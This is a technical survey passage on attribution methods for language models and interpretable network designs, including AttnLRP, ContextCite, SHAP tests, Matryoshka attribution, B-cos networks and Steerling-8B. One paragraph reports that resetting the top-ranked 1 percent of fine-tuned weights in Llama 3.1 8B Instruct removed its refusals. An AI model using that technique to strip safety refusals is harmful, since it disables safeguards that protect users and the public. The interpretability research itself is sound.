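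Present-day language models are transformers, which have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the original debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Averaging the weights over all heads gives good attributions for some language models and very poor ones for others. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone. Attention is therefore unreliable as an importance score by itself, but it can be a useful part of one.

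### Scoring the prompt

AttnLRP, introduced in 2024, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The original rules divide up weighted sums, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, x1·x2 at (2, 3) is 6, but gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. AttnLRP halves each score to 3, so the scores add up to the output. It also treats the scaling factor in the model's normalisation layers as a constant. It can then score every token with one forward and one backward pass. Arora, Acharya and colleagues class it as gradient times input with hand-made changes to the backward pass in *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026).

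ContextCite, also from 2024, uses only the model's predictions. It divides the supplied context into sentences, removes a random selection of them, and records the probability of the original answer. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a linear regression that predicts the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1 − p)), from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. The method is close to LIME, except that it doesn't give more weight to copies that resemble the original. The regression is sparse, meaning it sets most coefficients to zero, so 32 runs can be enough for a context with far more sentences than that if only a few of them matter.

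Each new answer needs its own set of runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this with AT2, which learns how far to trust each attention head:

score of a source = Σ (coefficient of head) × (attention of head to the source)

In one example, a model was asked for the shortest of a football player's three field goals. One head attended to the three distances, "27", "21" and "25", while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs in total. After that, each new explanation takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Including training, AT2 uses less computation than a method that needs 32 runs per answer after about 2,000 explanations.

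AT2 performed about as well as the regression approach with many removals, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention was quite inaccurate. Removing passages with low AT2 scores also improved the models' answers to questions that require facts from two passages.

Such questions expose a weakness of all linear scores. Suppose an answer's log-odds rise by 4 if two passages are both present, and by nothing if either is missing. With each passage present in half of the runs, the best linear fit is

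2·(first passage) + 2·(second passage) − 1

where each passage counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The fit predicts 3 for both passages, 1 for either alone and −1 for neither, and all of these are wrong. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact, but 1,000 tokens have almost 500,000 pairs and over 166 million triples.

SPEX, a method from 2025, searches for the few combinations of inputs that matter without testing them all. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination, and assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero. It removes inputs in a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, so that it can work out which combinations changed the output. This extends the search to about 1,000 inputs, but takes tens of thousands of runs of the model.

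ProxySPEX, the successor to SPEX, needs about a tenth as many model runs. It relies on the observation that when a large combination of inputs matters, some of its smaller parts usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX removes random parts of the input, fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the important combinations from them. It reproduced the outputs about 20 percent better than methods that score inputs one at a time. Even so, thousands of runs per explanation are hard to justify for routine use.

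| Method | Runs of the model for one explanation | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | One forward, one backward | Single tokens |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Sentences |
| AT2 | Less than one, after 64,000 for training | Tokens or sentences |
| SPEX | Tens of thousands | Combinations |
| ProxySPEX | About a tenth of SPEX | Combinations |

### A test with known sources

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged their scores by removing text, which may itself disturb the model. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) used cases in which the model's answer reveals its source. For example, a passage states that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on memory. The researchers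 then checked how well the five highest token scores indicated which source the model had used.

Across five language models, replacing tokens one at a time removed about 20 percent of the uncertainty for a typical combination of model and dataset. Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention removed only about 9 percent. MechLight, a new method, removed 16.5 percent and was the most consistent overall. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over a competing one, then shows what that head attended to. When two passages offered different answers, MechLight removed 24.9 percent of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used.

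These are low figures for methods meant to show users where an answer came from. Accuracy also fell as the passages grew longer. With two long passages, every method was biased towards one position. Token replacement and Integrated Gradients favoured the later passage, while the two attention methods favoured the earlier one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Integrated Gradients, which was run with only 10 points along its path, fewer than it usually needs for an accurate result. MechLight requires the competing answer in advance, which users often won't have. The poor result for last-layer attention still fits the earlier evidence that the choice of head matters a great deal.

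### From words to internal features

Researchers also score internal features, such as hidden units and attention heads, because even a perfect list of important words would not show what the model did with them. Another kind of internal feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can switch such a feature off or strengthen it and compare the effect with its attribution score.

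Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP and other attribution methods on GPT-2 Small, using a dictionary of 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews by these features, and used the methods to explain the probes. They then strengthened each of 116 features that were active often enough inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

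| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, nonlinear probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, nonlinear probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients had modest but statistically significant correlations with the size of the effect, though neither reliably predicted its direction. On the nonlinear probe, the attribution methods correlated much more strongly with each other (0.42 to 0.80), so their agreement did not prove they were accurate.

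The failure on direction has a simpler explanation than a fault in SHAP. To get one score per feature, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this gives

weight × (average over the 2,000 sentences − average over 100 background sentences)

Both averages estimate the same quantity, so their difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. In the example network, too, the signed SHAP values of x1 average to zero. The probe's own weights avoid this problem, which may be why they predicted direction better. The comparison is also mismatched, because the scores explain a probe while the interventions act on GPT-2.

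SHAP values for single sentences are a fairer test. Among features active in the sentence, they correlated positively but weakly with the direction of the effect (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other). In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a review. SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the changed features after additions but only 0.52 after deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

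### Learning which parts matter

Matryoshka attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, learns its scores by gradient descent. Every internal component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random budget k and gives component i a mask between 0 and 1:

maskᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ + c)))

Here sᵢ is the component's score, and the method chooses c so that the masks add up to k. A component with a mask of 1 keeps its normal value, one with a mask of 0 gets the value it would have on a different prompt, and masks in between blend the two values. The method then adjusts the scores to help the model keep its original answer.

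With scores of 2, 0 and −2, for example, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Raising the budget never lowers a mask, so each smaller selection is contained in the larger ones, and one training run ranks all the components. Older methods that learn masks need a separate run for each budget, which took about 50 times as much computation in this comparison.

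Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked components working normally and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. The complete model gets 1 on this scale, so a score of 5.6 means the reduced models preferred the right answer far more strongly than the complete one, which is odd for a faithful account of the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the benchmark and add a measure that counts only whether the right answer stays ahead. Their method did well on that measure too, and it beat AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients in their own tests.

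They also applied the method to weights, to find which changes during fine-tuning had taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse requests. Resetting the highest-ranked 1 percent of its weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals and preserved its other abilities. That is still about 80 million weights, and the scores measure importance only for refusal, whereas Garson's formula tried to rank the inputs in general from the weights alone.

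### Sufficient parts and complete explanations

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how a small set of components can give a misleading explanation. They split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 active parts, trained so that each prediction needs only a few. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six of the parts, the probability rises to 0.895. These six parts form two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb "lost".

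The six-part explanation looks complete only while the other parts are switched off. When Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary choose how far to switch each of the others back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 parts, selected with the adversary present, it stayed at 0.443. The six parts can produce the word, but other parts must also suppress competing words. They expect the same problem wherever researchers select components without such an adversary. That would include Matryoshka attribution, and the problem is one possible explanation for scores above those of the complete model.

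Bushnaq and colleagues trace the connections between parts by multiplying a slope by the activity of the earlier part. They warn that this systematically understates effects that pass through saturated attention, where a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose a head compares two tokens, and the first one's raw attention score is 10 higher. The first token's weight is then 0.99995, and the slope is only 0.000045. Multiplying the slope by 10 predicts that removing the difference in scores would lower the weight by 0.00045. The weight would actually fall to 0.5, a change about 1,100 times as large. They describe this as a known problem and do not measure how much it affects their own graphs. AttnLRP has the same weakness, because it also uses a local linear approximation for the step that turns scores into weights.

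Another problem is that different parts of a model may be able to produce the same effect. The research company Goodfire reported that removing 18 hidden units from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random units did not change the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller models and groups of 12 units to investigate whether such a group is the only one that produces the effect.

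One of the questions was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz took the activity of 12 selected units while the model processed an easier question, who the main character is, and copied it into the model's run on the harder one. This often made the model assign a higher probability to "Simba" than to "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 random units never had this effect on any question. The 12 selected units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

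| Model | Questions on which the 12 units changed the preferred answer | Fewest units needed for *The Lion King* | Of those questions, how many had two separate subsets that each sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the model's preference. An explanation that names only one of them can correctly describe that subset's effect, but it is wrong if it presents the subset as the only cause. Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the results. The experiment covered few questions and tested only units selected in advance, so the full models may contain other subsets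 that could change the preference.

Yavuz also found a group of units that passed the usual checks but was misleading. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 units to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the units had nearly the same activity on every question. The model depended on that constant signal, and there was no sign that the signal contained anything about the particular country. Zero is a choice of baseline for a unit, just as it is for an input, and here it made units with a general role look as if they stored a specific fact.

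## Networks built to report their own feature importance (2019 to 2026)

The methods above explain networks trained only to predict. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that in medicine and criminal justice, people should instead train models they can understand. Rudin's examples are mostly short lists of rules and point scores, but researchers have also built feature importance into neural networks for tables and photographs and, most recently, into a language model.

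### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model's calculations completely would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, for example, is wrong in one case out of ten, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model made them. US courts use COMPAS scores in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found an effect of race after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the race term may only have captured effects of age and criminal history that a linear model cannot fit.

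Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate on tables with meaningful columns, although this is the usual defence of them. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and the team gained more from interpreting its models and correcting the data. In Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS at predicting arrest within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS requires over 130 entries per person, and if 1 percent of entries contain a typing error, about 73 percent of the forms have at least one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

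COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is also too strong. It holds for a simple model that stands in for the whole network, as LIME's does, but an answer to a narrower question can be exactly right. The gradient of the example network at (2, 1) is exactly (1, 0.5), even though those two numbers do not reproduce the network. Rudin also concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed that one network had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine. A readable model does not guarantee a stable account of the data either. All the coefficients of the wage regression were visible, but the sign for age still changed from one refit to the next.

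Rudin's position is harder to defend for photographs and text because a single pixel, for example, has little meaning by itself. Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate there and asks for some interpretability inside them. Another objection is that interpretable models take more expertise and harder computation. Rudin answers that a flawed decision about someone's freedom is worse than the extra time an analyst spends. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, which would at least give a number for each case instead of a general argument about accuracy.

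### One small network per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave every feature a small neural network of its own and added up the outputs:

prediction = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Training adjusts all the small networks together. Afterwards each one is a curve that anyone can plot, however many weights it contains.

The example network already has this form, with the curves |x1| and 0.5·x2. At x1 = 2, the slope of the first curve is 1, its height is 2 and its height above its own average is 0. These are the gradient, the Integrated Gradients score with a baseline of zeros and the SHAP value. A reader with the curve has all three, and no longer needs to wonder which method is right. The curve also separates the three networks that share the same SHAP values in the discussion of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, since the curves for x1 are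 a V, a flat line and an upside-down V. (The heights need a convention, because adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from the other changes no prediction. Centring every curve on its average settles it.)

In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, these models were more accurate than logistic regressions and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models, which use boosted trees. *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020) warns that the small networks can overfit when data are scarce, and that making them smaller to prevent this may leave them unable to fit the curves.

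The restriction rules out interactions. For any sum of two curves,

f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

For x1·x2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no pair of curves can produce it. If we trained an additive network on x1·x2 with the inputs of the example network, its best fit would be two flat lines at zero. Its mean squared error would be about 28.4, the entire variance of the target. The curves would correctly show that neither input affects the model's output, but the model would be useless. Adding a network for each pair of features would solve the problem, but 30 features would require 435 extra networks.

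Collinearity is a slightly worse problem for additive networks than for linear regression. If two features are identical, an additive network can shift any curve from one to the other, not just a straight line, so one feature's plot might show a large bend that the other's exactly cancels.

### Penalties that remove inputs

*LassoNet* (2019) allows interactions between features but limits which features the network can use. Each feature connects to the hidden units and also directly to the output, where its weight acts like a regression coefficient. A penalty on the direct weights drives many of them to exactly zero, as in lasso regression. A feature's weights into the hidden units cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its direct weight, so a feature whose direct weight is zero is removed from the network entirely. Raising the penalty removes more features, and the order in which they are removed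 can serve as a ranking.

LassoNet selected the most informative pixels in part of the MNIST dataset and still classified the digits with high accuracy. In its developers' tests, it generally outperformed the leading feature selection methods.

A direct weight of zero in LassoNet means much more than a SHAP value of zero, because the feature then has no path to the output. Nonzero direct weights are harder to interpret. If the target is |x1|, for example, the best straight-line fit is flat, but LassoNet would have to give x1 some direct weight, say 0.1, before the hidden units could use it. Those units would then compute |x1| − 0.1·x1 to cancel the direct term, so the 0.1 would be unrelated to the size of x1's effect. Like the lasso, LassoNet can keep either of two identical features, and the choice may change with retraining.

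### B-cos networks

B-cos networks can explain a single prediction without a separate network for each feature. An ordinary unit's weighted sum w·x equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle θ between them. *B-cos Networks* (2022) raises the cosine to a power B, which *COMIX* (2025) writes in a form equivalent to

output = |w| · |x| · |cos θ|^B · (sign of cos θ)

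With B = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, a unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 5 for the input (5, 0). The input (3, 4) has the same length but a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, where an ordinary unit would output 3. Because a unit responds strongly only to inputs that point the same way as its weights, training pushes the weights to align with patterns in the data. On CIFAR-10 this alignment increased notably as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

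For any one input, the unit is still a weighted sum, with its weights multiplied by |cos θ|^(B−1). Stacking such layers gives

output = W(x)·x

where the weights W(x) depend on the input. Each pixel's value times its weight is its contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. ReLU networks without constants also have this property, so the main gain is the alignment, which is meant to make W(x) easier to read than a grainy gradient.

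Contributions can add up exactly to the output and still miss an input's influence. For the unit above, W(x) at (3, 4) is (0.6, 0), so x1 gets 1.8 and x2 gets 0. Yet setting x2 to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. x2 affects the output only by changing W(x), and its contribution leaves out that effect.

*B-cos Networks* reports competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10, even for a plain version without ReLU units. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted ordinary trained networks into B-cos networks. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, and they needed only a fraction of the training. They also converted CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and it remained competitive at classifying pictures it had not been specifically trained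 to classify.

### Teaching a language model what absence means

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI systems, released the language model Steerling-8B in February 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on this model, so the company has a commercial interest in the results below, which come from its own tests.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-hoc methods fail because ordinary training never prepares a model for the way these methods test it. In particular, training never teaches the model to recognize that an input is absent, so replacing a word with a row of zeros produces an off-distribution input.

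Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and fills them in one by one, beginning with the one it is most confident about. The model therefore routinely processes text with missing tokens. Its later instruction training also masked words in the prompts.

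Too much masking lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. During the main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20 to 80 percent, and the score fell by about a quarter from its peak. A shorter second stage, with evenly spread masking and a better mix of data, raised the score above that peak.

For input attribution, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The model trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word, although they say it trained on the states along the whole path. For example, training never includes a vector halfway between the mask and "cat". Masking a word and running the model again would avoid this problem, but would require one run per word. None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests the input scores, so their accuracy is still unknown.

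Even with a familiar baseline, we also still have to choose what to compare with. Suppose we trained the example network with its inputs masked at random. It would learn to fill in the average of |x1|, which is 2, whenever x1 is masked. At (2, 1) that would leave the output at 2.5, so x1 would score zero, as it does under SHAP. The mask stands for "unknown", which is a sensible meaning of absence for text, but it doesn't give the score for a comparison with x1 = 0. And if two words in a prompt provide the same information, masking only one of them changes the output little.

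### A sum over concepts

The second part of the design builds on the concept bottleneck, which dates from 2020. Such a network first predicts concepts that people have named, for example whether a bird has a hooked beak, and then derives its answer from those concepts alone. Steerling-8B has a looser version between its last transformer layer and the step that scores candidate words. It splits the model's internal vector at each token into three parts:

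vector = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

There are 33,732 known concepts with labels and 101,196 that the model discovers for itself. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over. The final step is linear, so the score of a candidate word splits in the same way:

score = Σ (activation of concept) × (match between concept and word) + residual's share

If "royalty" has an activation of 0.8 and a match of 5 with the word "throne", it contributes 4 to the word's score. Another concept with an activation of 0.5 and a match of 2 contributes 1. The residual adds 0.6, so the total score is 5.6.

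To get the labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a second model to label about 11 billion passages. In a small blind test, people rated how well labels fitted the words typical of a concept. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels other people had written.

The sum is exact, but it would be exact even with meaningless concepts, because the residual makes up any difference. The important measure is therefore the size of the residual. In the finished base model, the concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the contributions by absolute value. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which had no labels during training.

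The remaining 12.4 percent may matter more than its size suggests. A 1.5-billion-parameter version trained without a residual levelled off at about 31 percent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 36 percent for a version trained with one. But Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026), its announcement of the model, that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter version had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Perhaps the model needs the residual mainly during training.

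A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training on labels could make the model look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This cannot happen at the last step to a concept with a nonzero contribution, because the word scores include that contribution. A more serious concern is leakage, where a concept's activation carries information that its label leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, so that its contribution would be numerically correct but its label would be misleading. To discourage leakage, they often replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels early in training.

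The researchers also tested the concepts by adding a concept's vector to the model's earlier layers, which should make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strong the addition. The researchers attribute this to the absence of such additions in training, the same fault they find in other people's baselines. Further training that included them raised the average score for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, although text quality still scored only 1.06 out of 2.

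### Accuracy and scale

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its concept layer makes up about 4 percent of its parameters. The table compares its average benchmark scores, in percent, with those of open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The instruction-tuned versions were evaluated on a different set of tests.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
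|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 11 percent lower, close to the 10 percent that Madsen and colleagues report. The instruction-tuned version, which the company's platform uses, scores 26 percent below the average of its five competitors. The models also differ in data and computation, so neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability on performance.

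In a fairer test, the researchers compared small models with and without the concept layer on the same data, using both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. For both types, the error fell at least as fast with the layer as without it as computation increased. For ordinary models, the error was proportional to computation to the power −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the layer accounts for up to 89 percent of the smallest models' parameters and raises their error. The concepts' share of the contributions and the match between labels and words also improved with scale.

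These experiments make it unlikely that the penalty grows within the range they covered, a factor of about 50 in computation. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest experiment and has no ordinary counterpart for comparison. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

### Which problems remain

| Problem | Additive network | LassoNet | B-cos network | Steerling-8B |
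|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of baseline | Not needed to read a curve | Not needed to see which features are out | Always zeros | A mask the model knows |
| Interactions | Excluded | Allowed, unexplained | Hidden in W(x) | Allowed, unexplained below the concepts |
| Collinearity | Remains | One copy may disappear | Remains | Remains |
| Change on retraining | Remains | Remains | Remains | Known labels stay fixed, scores may change |

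These designs have made the most progress on baselines and the least on keeping explanations consistent after retraining. Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts and a fixed meaning of absence keep explanations comparable from one training run to the next. This helps, because the explanations from two versions of a model at least use the same terms. But two equally accurate versions can still activate the known concepts differently, and each learns its own additional ones. The impossibility proof for rankings applies to them as it does to any models that predict equally well but give features different importance.

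The larger problem for feature importance is that the concept layer does not show how much each input contributed to a concept. If a model outputs x1·x2 through a single concept, "the product", then at (2, 3) that concept accounts for the output of 6 exactly, but how to divide the 6 between x1 and x2 is still undetermined. In Steerling-8B, 32 transformer layers separate the words of the prompt from the concepts. The concept layer can show that "royalty" added 4 to the score of "throne", but to find out which words in the prompt activated "royalty", a user has to mask words or use Integrated Gradients.
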